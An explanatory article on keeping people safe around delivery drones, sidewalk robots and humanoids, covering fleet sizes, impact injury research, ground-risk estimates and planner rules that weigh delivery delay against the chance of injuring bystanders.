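# Keeping people safe around autonomous robots and delivery drones, and why decisions must be made on board

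## Robots and drones that work near people, and what controls them

Autonomous robots and delivery drones do physical jobs near people who aren't trained to work with them, such as pedestrians, hospital patients and families in their back yards. For decades, factories protected people from dangerous robots by putting the robots behind fences. A machine that delivers groceries to a house can't be fenced off, so its safety has to depend on how heavy it is, how it moves, what it does when a part fails and who can still tell it to stop. A machine's *mission* is the task its operator sent it to do, such as delivering a parcel. Its *on-board autonomy* is its ability to sense, decide and act using its own computers, without a network.

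### Three kinds of machine

Wing, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, flies small delivery drones called Hummingbirds, mostly from Walmart parking lots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, describes the Houston operation in its *Final Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC Proposed Drone Package Delivery Operations* (2026). The smaller of the two models weighs under 15 pounds with its parcel, and the larger weighs under 25. Both cruise at 59 mph, 150 to 300 feet up, then descend to 23 feet over the customer's yard and hover while lowering the parcel on a line.

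Wing's competitors fly much heavier aircraft. The figures below come from the FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026), which covers drone delivery nationwide. Speeds are converted from knots.

| Aircraft | Maximum take-off weight | Cruise speed | Height of the aircraft during delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing Hummingbird 7000W-B | 14 lb | 59 mph | 23 ft |
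| Wing Hummingbird 8000-A | 24.3 lb | 59 mph | 23 ft |
| Zipline P2 Zip | 63 lb | 47 mph | 330 ft |
| Amazon MK30 | 83.2 lb | 67 mph | 13 ft |

Amazon's MK30 is the heaviest of these aircraft and comes closest to people. It weighs about six times as much as the small Hummingbird and drops its package from 13 feet. Zipline's aircraft stays above the trees and lowers a tethered "droid", so only part of the machine gets near a person. The droid has its own sensors and thrusters, according to Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026).

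It is hard to find out how many of these aircraft are in service. DroneXL's *Wing* (2026), a trade publication's running profile of the company, counts 368 launch sites, or "nests", that the FAA has authorized across five metropolitan areas. Each can house up to 24 aircraft, so together they could hold at most 8,832. The American fleet is probably far smaller. In May 2026, Wing and Walmart's other drone partner were flying from only 66 Walmart stores between them, and 66 full nests would hold 1,584 aircraft. DroneXL asked Wing in September how many nests and aircraft were active and got no answer.

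Companies that run sidewalk robots disclose more. Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles company, operates roughly 1,000 wheeled robots that carry restaurant meals in four American and two Finnish cities (Gioino, *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*, 2026). Its competitor Serve Robotics deployed its 2,000th robot in December 2025 and works in 20 cities (Serve Robotics, 2026). Sidewalks often leave less than a meter between these robots and people. The robots move far more slowly than a cruising drone, and the longest drop they face is a curb, though some curbs around Abbot Kinney in Venice Beach are 14 inches high.

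In January 2026, Serve bought Diligent Robotics, the maker of Moxi, a wheeled robot that runs routine deliveries for clinical staff in more than 25 US hospital facilities, according to S&P Global (2026). Moxi shares corridors with people who may be ill, slow or on crutches, and who have less room to avoid it than pedestrians outdoors. Developers of humanoid robots, which walk on two legs, intend them for similar indoor work.

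### What makes the decisions

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safety of "embodied AI", meaning learned systems that act through a physical body, and sorts the parts of such a machine into four layers. The bottom layer contains the sensors, motors and power supply. The second contains the operating system, the drivers and the messaging software that passes data between components. The third handles perception, planning and control. The top layer contains what runs in the cloud, such as software updates, training and fleet data.

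The scheme works well for tracing how a fault or an attack in one layer leads to a physical injury. But it has no layer for the people in charge, and it puts a tiny correction to a motor's speed in the same layer as the choice of a route. A slightly different division works better for following a delivery.

A *control loop* reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target, corrects the motors and repeats, typically hundreds of times a second in a hovering drone. A *planner* works out the path or sequence of actions that the loops follow. A *cloud service* is software on the operator's servers that handles information no single machine has, such as where the rest of the fleet is. A *remote supervisor* is a person elsewhere who watches one or more machines and can advise, stop or redirect them. The cloud service and the supervisor depend on the *command link*, the radio or cellular connection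 that carries orders to the machine and its status back. A *lost link* is a break in that connection long enough that nobody can direct the machine remotely.

### One delivery from order to return

In the sample order in Wing's *Meet the drones taking delivery to new heights*, the company's system picks a route when the customer taps "Order." According to the FAA's Houston assessment, Wing's planning software assigns an aircraft, plots a path out and back that stays clear of other flights, and finalizes it before takeoff. The software can route around schools and day-care centers depending on the time of day, and it varies the paths so that no one street gets all the traffic. Wing also exchanges planned routes with other drone companies, and the software automatically shifts paths when two conflict, according to Raju's *Wing Drone Delivery* (2026), a set of company slides for an aviation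 meeting. Keeping flights apart requires information about all of them, so this planning belongs in a cloud service and could hardly run on a single drone.

As a condition of approval, the FAA typically requires the operator to plan for failures by choosing alternate landing areas before each flight and telling the pilot where they are. These must be places where few people are likely to be in the open, such as forest, farmland or prairie.

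By then the drone has already passed a morning test, hovering at about 6 feet for about a minute while it checked its systems. At 1:07 a worker at the shop hangs the package on a pickup station, and the drone takes off to collect it. It descends to 14.5 feet, lowers a hook and moves about 10 feet sideways so that the station's Y-shaped arms guide the hook onto the package. By 1:11 the package is on its way.

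In cruise, the drone relies mainly on control loops to hold its path and its single set airspeed whatever the wind, while on-board software runs constant health checks, according to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*. The drone travels about 26 meters per second.

Other aircraft are harder to avoid. Wing relies on ADS-B, a standard system by which aircraft broadcast their position, so it learns only about aircraft that broadcast. Greenawalt (2026), in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, an article on Amazon's own news site, writes that Amazon's drones monitor the airspace independently and make safety decisions in real time. The difference matters because some older planes carry no transmitter. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the resulting dispute. Some drone makers want more crewed aircraft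 to carry transmitters, while private pilots' organizations reply that the drones should do the avoiding.

At 1:16 the drone arrives, descends to 23 feet and checks the drop zone for obstacles such as cars or trampolines. It can shift to a clear spot before it lowers the package. The drone has to make this small planning decision on board, when it is closest to people, because a server could not have made it at 1:00, when the trampoline might not have been there. About 30 seconds later the drone retracts the line, climbs, flies back and lands on a pad that charges it wirelessly.

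If something goes wrong on the way, the drone can abandon the delivery and return, or make what Wing calls a contingency landing, a slow descent aimed at trees or fields. Raju's slides list fault monitoring and contingency management among the on-board functions.

Wing intends its remote pilots to have little involvement in individual flights. They watch the weather and air traffic for many flights at once, and no single flight needs a human at the controls. The drones fly *beyond visual line of sight* (BVLOS), meaning that no operator can see them directly. Raju gives the permitted ratio as one pilot to 32 aircraft under the American air-carrier rules that Wing uses for BVLOS delivery, and one to 50 in Australia. A pilot who divided each minute equally among 32 drones would have less than two seconds for each, which is enough to notice an approaching storm front but not to help a drone deal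 with an obstacle such as a trampoline.

Sidewalk robots divide the work in a similar way. When a Coco robot meets an obstacle, the company's system classifies it, adds it to a shared map and assigns it a lifetime, perhaps six hours for a toppled e-scooter or a week for construction work. Robots then use the map to plan their routes and check whether the obstacle is still there. The map can help a robot avoid a blocked street, but its entries may be hours old, so the robot can detect a child who has just stepped out of a doorway only from what it senses at the time.

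### Hazard, severity, likelihood and risk

Safety engineers use a handful of ordinary words in fixed senses. A *hazard* is anything that could cause harm, such as a spinning propeller or a 14-pound aircraft above a street. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be, from a bruise to a death, and researchers have put numbers on what a human body can take. *Likelihood* is how often the harm can be expected, per flight, per hour or per year. *Risk* combines the two, in the simplest version by multiplication:

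risk = likelihood × severity

The unit attached to a likelihood matters, because a rate that looks tiny for one flight can look quite different across a city. Suppose that one flight in a million ended in an uncontrolled landing (the figure is invented). Wing's authorizations allow 400 flights a day from each of 368 nests, or 147,200 flights a day, which would mean an uncontrolled landing about once a week. Wing claims only a few thousand deliveries a day, far below that limit. Most such landings would hit nobody. The chance that a falling or landing aircraft hurts people below is called *ground risk*.

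Safeguards reduce either the severity of harm or its likelihood. Wing builds its drones mostly of foam to make an impact less severe, and fits them with spare motors, batteries and navigation systems to make one less likely. The risk that remains after all the safeguards is the *residual risk*. It is never zero, and someone has to decide to accept it. In November 2026, for example, an Amazon MK30 drone hit a power line in Michigan and damaged a garage, as Daleo reported in *Amazon Drone Damages Michigan Resident's Garage* (2026).

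Feng and colleagues want a wider definition of safety, in which a machine stays controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned with what people intend, even under random faults, deliberate attacks and unusual surroundings. Most of this is harder to measure than a crash rate. Including attacks makes sense because a robot that misses an obstacle hits it just as hard whether the cause was a stray reflection or an attacker's laser. Feng and colleagues also treat recovery as a property in its own right because physical actions typically can't be undone.

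### Why the safe state differs from machine to machine

A machine's *safe state* is the condition it should enter when it cannot continue, chosen to put people in the least danger. For a wheeled robot, this usually means braking and staying put. Many wheeled robots have a *protective stop*, which halts them automatically when a person comes too close or the system finds a fault. Where the robot stops still matters, because a robot on a crosswalk is in the path of traffic once the light changes, and one in a hospital doorway may block a bed.

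Unlike a sidewalk robot, a drone can't brake and stay put. It can hover, but only until its battery runs out, and then it falls. Ignoring air resistance, an object takes a little over four seconds to fall from 300 feet, and if it started at Wing's cruising speed, it would land more than 100 meters further on. To be safe, a drone has to land somewhere without people, and it needs working motors, power and navigation to get there. Backup components therefore matter much more on a drone than on a sidewalk robot. Zipline adds a parachute. DroneXL lists none for Amazon's MK30 or Wing's Hummingbirds, and Wing has not answered DroneXL's questions about what a Hummingbird does once it loses lift.

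Legged robots pose a different problem because they need working motors even to stand still. A humanoid on two feet behaves roughly like a pole balanced on end. If its center of mass is at height *h*, a small lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(*h*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. For a height of one meter, that is about a third of a second, so a two-degree lean becomes thirty degrees in roughly one second unless the motors correct it. If the knees went limp, the robot would fall even sooner. The red button that cuts the power makes a wheeled machine safe but could drop a humanoid onto the person who pressed it. It is safer for the robot to kneel or sit down under power before switching off, but this again requires most of the machine to still work.

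Designers of all these machines must therefore decide how to weigh the mission against harm. A drone carrying a parcel when a motor starts to fail could continue, turn back or land in the nearest field, and each choice balances the risks of a late delivery, a wrecked aircraft and an injured bystander differently. Designers must also decide which decisions the machine must still be able to make, from receiving an order to returning, if it loses its command link.

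## Working out how badly and how often people could be hurt

A designer who has to weigh a late parcel against an injured bystander needs to estimate how bad the injury would be and how often it would happen. Researchers have measured severity fairly directly, by pressing probes into volunteers until they felt pain and by firing drones at crash-test dummies and cadavers. Likelihood is much less certain because it is calculated by multiplying several estimates, and at least one of them is usually close to a guess.

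### How hard a robot may press or hit

Many factories now use *collaborative robots*, arms that work beside people without a fence. The international specification ISO/TS 15066 lists the maximum force and pressure that such a robot may apply to each of 29 points on the body. The limits are meant to keep accidental contact from going beyond the onset of pain. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) added this material to its main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. The contents list of BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition of the standard's second part, includes entries for limiting a robot's power and force and for checking the body limits.

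The limit is a force in newtons for a blunt surface, which spreads its load, and a pressure in newtons per square centimeter for a narrower, harder one. The pressure limits for pinching come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, which DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, summarizes in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. Researchers pressed a small probe into 100 healthy adults at 29 points, increasing the force steadily until it began to hurt. The median subject felt pain at 15 newtons on the chewing muscle and at 58 newtons on the pad of the index finger. On the fingertip, the most sensitive tenth of subjects felt pain at 35 newtons or less, and the least sensitive tenth only at 102 or more. The probe left small bruises 16 times in 12,047 measurements.

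The limits for knocks had a weaker basis, because the specification's drafters had to estimate them from published literature. A team that included researchers from Fraunhofer IFF in Magdeburg set out to replace them in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. The 112 subjects wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they wouldn't tense up before a blow. The experimenter swung a weighted pendulum at them, a little faster each time, until they said stop. The team's doctors ruled out blows to the neck, so the proposed neck limit is the temple's limit multiplied by 1.2. For blunt contact, people could take 1.1 to 2.7 times as much force in a brief knock as in a slow pinch.

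The pinching limits are less strict than the phrase "onset of pain" suggests. They are set at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds, so three in four of the people tested would already have felt pain at the limit. The safety margin is between pain and injury, since bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force that first hurts. Given this margin, and because pain-based limits make robots slow, the Fraunhofer team asks whether such limits are too cautious and wants a debate about setting them closer to the onset of injury.

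That may be reasonable for healthy factory workers, but it is harder to defend in a hospital corridor. Both teams tested only people of working age, from 16 to 67 at the widest, and the Fraunhofer team excluded anyone whose medical condition might cause complications. DGUV warns that the Mainz results don't readily transfer to sick people. Neither experiment shows how much of the threefold margin would remain for a toddler or an 85-year-old with brittle bones.

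ISO (2025) excludes service robots, consumer products, healthcare, airborne uses and any site open to the public. So the most carefully measured contact limits don't apply to sidewalk robots, hospital robots like Moxi or drones, although a cautious designer can still use them.

These pain limits would be hard for a sidewalk robot to meet. A moving machine carries energy equal to half its mass times its speed squared, so a 45 kg robot at 2 meters per second carries ½ × 45 × 2² = 90 joules. The hardest blow the Fraunhofer pendulum could deliver, 20 kg at 1.25 meters per second, carried about 16 joules. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* describes tests well beyond the pain limits, in which a service robot hit dummies at 3.1 meters per second, about 7 mph. The child dummy's readings implied a 50% risk of serious injury to the chest, 20% to the neck and 14%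 to the head. For the adult, the risk of a broken shin was 33%. Slowing the same robot to 2 meters per second would remove almost 60% of its energy.

### Why energy carried is not energy transferred

If Amazon's 83-pound (37.6 kg) MK30 drone fell from its delivery height of about 4 meters, it would hit the ground with about 1,480 joules of energy (37.6 × 9.81 × 4). It would hit a standing adult's head with a little under 60% of that energy, because it would have fallen a shorter distance.

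But a person doesn't absorb everything a machine carries. Some of the energy goes into pushing them away. If a machine of mass *m₁* hits a person of mass *m₂* at speed *v* and the two move off together, the energy left to deform them is

½ × (*m₁m₂* / (*m₁* + *m₂*)) × *v*²

When a 45 kg robot hits someone at 2 meters per second, the collision energy is 56 joules for a 75 kg adult and 32 joules for a 25 kg child. Either of them would face the full 90 joules if their back were against a wall, and more if the wheels kept driving. The child is still at risk despite the lower figure, because the impact also pushes them backward at 1.3 meters per second and they will probably fall.

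The machine and the body then absorb the remaining energy between them. The softer one absorbs more because it gives way further under the same force. A bumper ten times as soft as a shin absorbs ten-elevenths of that energy, which is why foam and flexible plastic help so much.

American drone rules try to allow for this. Part 107 of the federal aviation rules covers drones under 55 pounds, and eCFR's *Operations Over Human Beings* (2021), the government's online text, sorts flights over people into four categories:

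- **Category 1** drones weigh no more than 0.55 pounds.
- **Category 2** drones can weigh more, but must injure a person less than a rigid object would by transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules). A one-pound block carries that much after falling 11 feet.
- **Category 3** raises the figure to 25 foot-pounds (34 joules). These drones may not fly over open-air crowds. They may fly over a closed site whose occupants know about them, and elsewhere they may not linger above anyone who is in the open and not part of the operation.
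- **Category 4** drones need an airworthiness certificate and have no fixed energy figure.

Categories 2 and 3 limit the injury a drone can cause, not the energy it carries, so a soft drone can legally carry far more than 11 foot-pounds.

Part 107's rules don't apply to the big delivery fleets, though. The MK30 and Zipline's 63-pound aircraft are too heavy, and Wing, whose drones are light enough, delivers under air-carrier rules. These operators need separate approval, as they do in countries that use the risk-scoring procedure called SORA. Part 107 is still useful for judging their drones because it led to the best impact tests available.

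### What happened when researchers hit heads with drones

The FAA paid a group of universities called ASSURE to find out what a falling drone does to a person. Arterburn, Ewing and colleagues (2017), in *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation*, used the DJI Phantom 3, a 2.7-pound plastic camera drone. They dropped it onto the head of a crash-test dummy, and later did the same with blocks of wood and steel of equal weight. These are the results that Lawrence (2017), in *Release of ASSURE's Ground Collision Severity Research*, presented for the FAA:

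| Object | Energy at impact | Chance of head injury | Chance of neck injury | Chance of death from a head impact, by older curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom 3 | 100–103 ft-lb | 0.01–0.03% | 11–13% | 98–99% |
| Wood block | 116–120 ft-lb | 99–100% | 63–69% | 99–100% |
| Steel block | 114–121 ft-lb | 99–100% | 61–72% | 99–100% |

Stiffness caused most of the jump from 0.03% to 99%. The blocks carried only about 15% more energy than the drone, which is too little to explain it. The older curves, from American missile ranges, are based on injuries from metal fragments. They predict almost certain death from all three objects, which is badly wrong for plastic drones.

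Arterburn and colleagues also plotted the dummy's peak head acceleration against impact energy. Earlier experiments had put the onset of skull fracture at 198 g, or 198 times the acceleration of gravity. The dummy's head reached that level at about 23 foot-pounds when hit by the blocks and at 181 when hit by the Phantom, or 128 with a statistical safety margin. The drone therefore needed about eight times as much energy to produce the same head acceleration. This ratio applies only to the Phantom, and a drone with a stiffer frame would have a different one.

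A later and larger study, *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation 2017-2019* (Arterburn, Olivares and colleagues, 2021), tested 16 drones and other objects weighing 0.75 to 13.2 pounds. The team made drones fail in flight to learn how they tumble and how fast they fall, then reproduced such impacts in 133 tests on full dummies and 41 on cadavers. Drones were used in 33 of the cadaver tests, and one broke a bone when a Phantom 3 hit the forehead at 71 feet per second (48 mph), leaving a skull fracture 5.1 inches long. At that speed the drone carried about 200 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, eight times the Category 3 figure. Seventeen of the drone impacts exceeded 198 g, and 16 of those broke no bones.

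This is encouraging about small plastic drones, but the sample is tiny. One fracture in 33 impacts is 3%, and the true rate for hits like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 16%. Even that range assumes the impacts were independent, which they weren't, because the team had only four cadavers. Cadavers also can't show concussion, which most of the impacts would probably have caused, judging by criteria from football and car-crash research.

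Unlike the old missile-range curves, tests with dummies may understate how badly a drone could hurt someone. In four matched tests, the dummy's head acceleration averaged 40% lower than the cadavers'. The dummy also has the build of an average man, and a child's head and neck could respond quite differently.

The force of a collision depends heavily on how squarely the drone hits. In one cadaver test, pitching the Phantom down by 9 degrees and moving it 2 inches off center cut the head's acceleration by 73%, because the drone rolled off and kept much of its energy. Most real hits are presumably glancing, so the laboratory's worst cases overstate the typical injury. Arterburn and colleagues say someone still has to work out how often the worst cases would happen in real life.

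They also measured how impacts at the legal limits affect a dummy's head. A wood block carrying 11 foot-pounds of energy accelerated the head at about 198 g, and one carrying 25 foot-pounds accelerated it at about 384 g. The second block scored 1,333 on the head-injury scale that car regulators use, where 1,170 corresponds to a 30% chance of serious injury. A Category 3 drone can therefore be legal and still have roughly a one-in-three chance of seriously injuring someone it hits squarely, which is a good reason to keep it away from crowds. ASTM, a standards body, has since published test methods, based partly on this work, that manufacturers can use to check their drones.

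None of these results can simply be scaled up to an 83-pound aircraft, because the heaviest object tested weighed less than a sixth as much. A parachute would help, but the first ASSURE study takes 18 feet per second as the slowest descent at which a canopy reliably stays open. At that speed, an 83-pound drone still carries about 420 foot-pounds (570 joules) of energy, more than three times the study's limit of 128 foot-pounds for a Phantom. Only drones weighing less than about 25 pounds would stay under that limit at the same speed.

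### Estimating how often someone would die

For a drone to kill someone on the ground, it has to come down out of control, a person has to be in the patch it hits, nothing overhead can protect them, and the blow has to be fatal. Multiplying the rate of the first event by the chances of the others gives a simple formula:

expected deaths per flight hour = failure rate × people per square meter × area struck × share of people unsheltered × chance that a hit kills

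Suppose a drone comes down out of control once in 10,000 flight hours, over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometer, or 0.002 per square meter. It strikes an area of 10 square meters, which contains 0.02 people on average. Suppose also that a fifth of people are outdoors without cover, and that half of those hit die.

0.0001 × 0.002 × 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0000002

That is two deaths in 10 million flight hours. The inputs are invented but not absurd. A fleet of 1,000 such drones, each flying four hours a day, would log 1.46 million hours a year and kill someone about every three and a half years. A fleet of 10,000 would kill about three people a year.

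Arterburn and colleagues give a rate of 3.57 deaths per 100 million flight hours for hobbyists' model aircraft, about a sixth of the rate in the example. Numbers this small are easy to misread, and the first version of their report gave the rate as 3.57 per *thousand* hours, which is 100,000 times too high.

The area in which a falling drone can hit someone is larger than the drone itself. Suppose a drone is 2 meters across and a person is 0.6 meters wide. If the drone falls straight down, it hits anyone whose center is within 1.3 meters of its own, an area of π × 1.3² = 5.3 square meters. If it comes in at 45 degrees, it can also hit people 1.8 meters tall during its last 1.8 meters of horizontal travel, for a total of 10 square meters. At a shallower 10 degrees, the total is 32 square meters.

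The next table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their example values. The ranges are illustrative.

| Factor | Example | Range | Deaths per 10 million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per flight hour | 0.0001 | 0.000001 to 0.001 | 0.02 to 20 |
| People per square meter | 0.002 | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Area struck (square meters) | 10 | 5 to 32 | 1 to 6.4 |
| Share of people unsheltered | 0.2 | 0.05 to 1 | 0.5 to 10 |
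| Chance that a hit kills | 0.5 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.04 to 4 |

Population density varies a lot from place to place, but an operator can look it up and plan routes around it. The main problem is that a census records where people live, not where they are during the day. The chance that a hit kills is also uncertain, since the missile-range curves and the dummy tests give very different estimates. Testing can reduce this uncertainty, but for a drone as heavy as an MK30 it is prudent to assume that chance is near 1.

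The failure rate is the least certain factor, especially for a new design. Proving a low rate takes an enormous amount of flying, and some uncertainty would remain even then. The National Academies' *Advancing Aerial Mobility* (2020) explains that hardware fails at random, so engineers can estimate how often it will fail. Software almost always follows its instructions exactly, and causes an accident when those instructions are wrong for the situation. If a bug shows up only in one kind of weather, it has no meaningful hourly rate until someone knows how often that weather occurs. When that weather does occur, the bug may affect the whole fleet on the same afternoon. A failure rate calculated from motor and battery failures would also leave out a crash like the MK30's in Michigan, where the drone hit a power line before it lost control, according to Daleo.

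Multiplying averages also assumes that the factors are independent. This assumption fails when a delivery drone comes down low over a yard where somebody may be waiting for a parcel. One customer in a 100-square-meter yard makes a density of 0.01 people per square meter, five times the suburb's average, and the unsheltered share is 1 instead of 0.2. If the drone failed then, the expected number of deaths would be 25 times what the formula gives for an average moment. An accurate estimate therefore has to treat cruise and delivery separately.

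For a sidewalk robot, counting close passes makes more sense than counting falls. If a robot passes 60 people an hour, fails to yield to one in a million, and injures a tenth of those it touches, it causes six injuries per million hours. These figures are also invented. At that rate, a fleet of 2,000 robots working ten hours a day would injure about 44 people a year.

### Harms that these sums miss

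Propeller blades can cut someone badly with very little energy. Part 107 therefore has a separate rule that bans drones in Categories 1 to 3 from having exposed rotating parts that would lacerate skin. In the Federal Register (2021), the FAA compares its reasoning to car-safety regulators' reasoning about window glass, which was that facial cuts rank as minor injuries but can disfigure. Lawrence calls blade guards critical to safe flight over people.

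Total energy is also a poor guide to puncture wounds. The first ASSURE study describes a Syracuse University experiment in which researchers dropped a 3-pound drone from about 8 feet. The drone delivered 0.1 joules per square centimeter when it landed flat and 15.6 when it landed on the tip of one arm, which went 20 millimeters into a rack of pork ribs. The same energy density didn't cause the same penetration when the researchers wrapped the ribs in a skin-like covering.

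The lithium-polymer batteries in most small drones can catch fire after a crash. Arterburn and colleagues found that many of the tests manufacturers run on them come from consumer electronics and don't match the forces of hitting the ground. A battery can also break loose in flight. It is dense and rigid and meets little air resistance, so it falls faster than the drone and can do more damage than the drone would at the same energy. The second ASSURE study recommends federal standards for battery latches.

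Someone can trip over a stopped robot, and a wheelchair user who can't get past it may have to go into the road. The robot still scores zero in every calculation above because it has no kinetic energy. To count these harms, an operator has to record where its robots stop and for how long, as well as what they hit.

Humanoid robots can also topple onto people. If we model a humanoid that weighs 60 kg and stands 1.7 meters tall as a uniform pole pivoting at its feet, its fall releases 60 × 9.81 × 0.85, or about 500 joules. Its head reaches the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or about 7 meters per second, which is faster than if the head had dropped freely from that height. If all the robot's weight then rested on one spot, it would keep pressing down with about 590 newtons, ten times the force at which the median volunteer in Mainz felt pain in a fingertip. A small child underneath might not be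 able to get out.

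## Ranking the mission against the safety of people

After estimating how badly and how often a machine could hurt someone, a designer still has to give it a rule for weighing that risk against the mission. The rule applies even in routine moments, such as when a sidewalk robot could save a minute by squeezing past a bus queue. Designers commonly write this rule in one of four ways, which can lead to opposite decisions from the same estimates.

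### Four rules for the same choice

Suppose a planner is comparing several possible plans. Call a plan *x*, its cost to the mission *C(x)*, measured here in seconds of delay, and its risk *R(x)*, meaning likelihood times severity. The simplest rule adds the two into a weighted score and picks the plan with the lowest total:

minimize *C(x)* + λ*R(x)*

The weight λ sets how heavily harm counts against delay. If every injury counts equally, the planner will delay the mission by up to λ seconds to avoid one injury. *MOAR Planner* (2026), a route planner for inspection drones, uses a similar weighted sum of safety, time and energy, and adjusts the weights during flight according to risk.

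A designer can instead set a fixed limit on risk and let the planner minimize delay among the plans that respect it:

minimize *C(x)*, subject to *R(x)* ≤ *R*max

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) applies a limit of this kind to self-driving cars. The software rates the severity of harm from 0 to 1. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the limit, the car stays behind them.

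The third rule limits the probability of harm and ignores its severity, so a brush against a sleeve counts the same as a broken hip:

minimize *C(x)*, subject to *P*(harm) ≤ ε

de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, set ε at 5% for a simulated robot among pedestrians. Their planner draws 1,237 samples of how the people nearby might move over the next four seconds, then looks for a path that misses all of them except the odd outlier. A 5% limit is less alarming than it sounds because the robot makes a new plan 20 times a second and rarely follows one to the end. But the guarantee is only as good as the predictions, and in the simulations the planner knew exactly how likely each movement was.

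The last rule is a strict order, which mathematicians call *lexicographic* because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match:

minimize *R(x)* first, then use *C(x)* to break ties

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives this rule from an axiom called "Safety First", under which any chance of the unsafe outcome makes a plan worse than every safe plan. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a related system that ranks many rules by priority, which the company nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. The safety benchmark in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores robots the same way, counting a run that causes harm as harmful even if the robot finishes its task.

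### A shortcut that saves 60 seconds

Suppose a shortcut saves 60 seconds but raises the chance of injuring someone from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, an increase of 0.0000099. A weighted planner takes the shortcut if its designer counts an injury as equivalent to less than 60 / 0.0000099, or about 6.1 million, seconds of delay.

That is 70 days for a broken wrist, a trade that looks worse across a fleet than for a single robot. If robots took the shortcut 100,000 times a day, they would injure about one person a day instead of one every 100 days. If the operator valued a robot's time at $20 an hour (an invented figure), the break-even price would be about $34,000 per injury.

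A limit of 1 in a million on the probability of injury forbids the shortcut whether it saves a minute or an hour. A limit of 1 in a million on risk, which is probability multiplied by harm, could allow or forbid it depending on how severe the likely injury is. If the likely injury is a bruise that counts as 0.05 on the harm scale, the shortcut has a risk of 0.0000005, which is half the limit. If it is a broken leg that counts as 0.5, the risk is five times the limit.

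Limits have their own oddities. A planner that minimizes only delay has no reason to be careful below the limit, so it would accept a 9-in-10-million chance of injury to save one second. The designer also has to say what the limit covers. If it covered the average over many trips, the fastest permitted policy would be to take the shortcut at random on one trip in 11:

1/11 × 0.00001 + 10/11 × 0.0000001 = 0.000001

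People along the shortcut would then face ten times the risk limit on the trips that use it. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that planners with a limit on average risk may have to randomize like this, while planners that rank their goals in a strict order never have to.

But if safety ranks strictly above the mission, no benefit can justify any added risk. A robot following this order would refuse a shortcut that saved an hour but raised the chance of injury from 1 in 10 million to 1.001 in 10 million. It would never leave the depot if staying there were an option. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict ordering suits only goals that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a softer version, which compares plans on the second goal once both meet a threshold on the first.

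| Rule | Does it take the shortcut? | What does it do when every plan is dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | Yes, if an injury costs less than 6.1 million seconds | Picks the lowest total, which may not be the least dangerous plan |
| Limit on risk | Depends on how bad the injury would be | Gives no answer without a fallback |
| Limit on probability | No, if the limit is 1 in a million | Gives no answer without a fallback |
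| Strict order | No | Picks the least dangerous plan |

The last column matters when every plan breaks the limit, for example because a cyclist swerves in front of the robot. Geisslinger and colleagues' software then ignores comfort and speed and minimizes only risk until an acceptable path reappears. de Groot and colleagues slow the robot down. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) describes another remedy, in which the controller can break its safety limits but incurs a penalty when it does. If the designer tunes the penalties badly, the robot may accept large violations to keep following its intended motion. Using penalties brings back the weighted score in the situation where giving harm too little weight is most dangerous.

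For machines near the public, the most defensible choice is probably to set a limit on risk, use a weighted score to choose among the plans that meet it, and fall back on the plan with the least risk if none do. Geisslinger and colleagues built roughly this kind of system.

### Who sets the price or the limit

On sidewalks, the company operating the robots largely chooses λ, *R*max or ε. In *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*, Streeter (2026), Serve's head of safety, writes that the company assesses the risks before a launch, defines "acceptable thresholds for risk acceptance," and reviews them after incidents. Serve also agrees on standards and reporting procedures with city departments. But Streeter gives no figures, so a pedestrian can't find out what chance of injury Serve considers acceptable.

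A company that decides how much weight its robot gives to an injury also profits from the seconds the robot saves, so it has a reason to set that weight low. Lawsuits and bad publicity give it a reason to set the weight higher, but only for harms that people notice and can trace to the robot.

Geisslinger and colleagues think society as a whole should decide the limit. Governments already trade risk against mobility when they set speed limits. The researchers suggest using how safely humans drive as a first guide to the limit for cars, but expect people to demand much better from a machine. Delivery drones have no such obvious baseline. The closest is probably the van that would otherwise deliver the parcel, although a van mainly endangers people on or near the road and a drone also flies over their gardens.

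Separating responsibility for speed from responsibility for safety is one way to stop the people in charge of speed from quietly discounting safety. *A Novel Immune Algorithm for Multiparty Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) models drone routing with two decision makers, one concerned with path length, energy and changes of height, and the other with deaths and damage to property. Someone still has to choose a route when the two disagree.

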